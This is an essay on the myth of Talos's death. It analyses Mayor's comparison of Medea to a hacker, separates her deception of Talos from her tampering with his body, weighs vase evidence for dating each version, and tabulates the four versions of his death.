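Mayor often compares Medea to a hacker. On *Mindscape*, she calls Medea "kind of like a hacker" who finds Talos's point of weakness and exploits it. She tells *Smithsonian* that even the most sophisticated creation has weak spots, which a hacker will sooner or later find and exploit. In *Engelsberg Ideas*, the weaknesses are his emotions and the bolt on his ankle.

Deceiving Talos and tampering with his body work differently. To deceive him, Medea has to give him a false belief that he then acts on, even if he only stands still. The deception fails if he sees through it. To tamper with his body, she has to change a part of it directly, and his beliefs make no difference. Pulling out the nail would kill him even while he slept, but he would have to be awake for her to deceive him with a promise.

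In Apollodorus, Medea deceives Talos and then tampers with his body. She promises him immortality to get to his ankle, then kills him by drawing out the nail. The promise alone would have left him alive, but without it she would have had to reach the nail while he threw stones at her.

Computer criminals often work in the same order. They may trick an employee into giving them a password, which security specialists call "social engineering", and then use the password to damage the system. The comparison fits Medea's whole plan quite well, though her case is unusual because Talos is both the employee and the system. She deceives him in order to tamper with his own body.

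The comparison is weaker if hacking means taking control. Medea never makes Talos work for her by, say, throwing stones at the Cretans or carrying the Argonauts ashore. He simply stops performing his task. Pulling a stopper out of a vein also takes less skill than the word "hacker" suggests, although she did have to know which part to pull. The *Bryn Mawr Classical Review* distinguishes a "black box", whose workings somebody could in principle learn, from a mystery beyond human understanding. It regards Talos, whose breakdown reveals how he is made, as Mayor's strongest evidence that Greeks could think of artificial beings as knowable. Medea fits that view well, since she goes straight to the nail.

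Separating the two steps also affects how early we can date the manipulation. On *Mindscape*, Mayor recounts the bargain and then says that vase paintings prove this version is very ancient, because they show Jason removing the bolt with a tool. But none of the paintings shows a promise, so at most they date the tampering, not the bargain, to the fifth century BCE.

Radanliev relies even more heavily on a vase. He argues that Medea's gesture and closeness to Talos on the Ruvo krater show "epistemic manipulation", an attack on what Talos knows or believes, and he calls Talos "cognitively brittle". But nobody on that krater touches Talos's ankle, and Medea stands to one side with a bowl. Apollodorus would have been a much better source for the claim.

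Radanliev also describes Talos as a guard who doesn't deliberate and can't tell a pirate from a trader or a refugee. Such a guard might be easy to fool, but he would not weigh an offer of eternal life. Radanliev therefore places the danger in the decisions of the people who design such guards and give them authority, whereas Mayor places it in desires that the designers never intended. Apollodorus's Talos can listen and believe, so he is closer to Mayor's.

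### What each death requires

Of the four versions of Talos's death, only the one in which Medea makes him a promise requires him to want something. Readers who think of Talos as a machine with desires therefore have to rely on that version, which those who think of him as mindless have to reject. In the table, "contact" means that the attacker has to touch Talos.

| Death | What the attacker targets | Is contact needed? | What Talos must be like |
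|---|---|---|---|
| Evil eye (Apollonius) | His sight; a rock then opens the vein | No, Medea stays on the ship | He can see, a spell can unsteady him, and the skin at his ankle can tear |
| Drugs (Apollodorus) | His sanity | Unknown; the drugs have to reach him somehow | He has a mind that can go mad and a body that drugs can affect |
| False promise (Apollodorus) | His wish for immortality, then the nail | Yes, to draw out the nail | He understands speech, can believe a lie, wants to live for ever, and has a nail that comes out |
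| Arrow (Apollodorus) | His body | No, Poeas shoots from a distance | He has a weak point at the ankle; he needs no mind |
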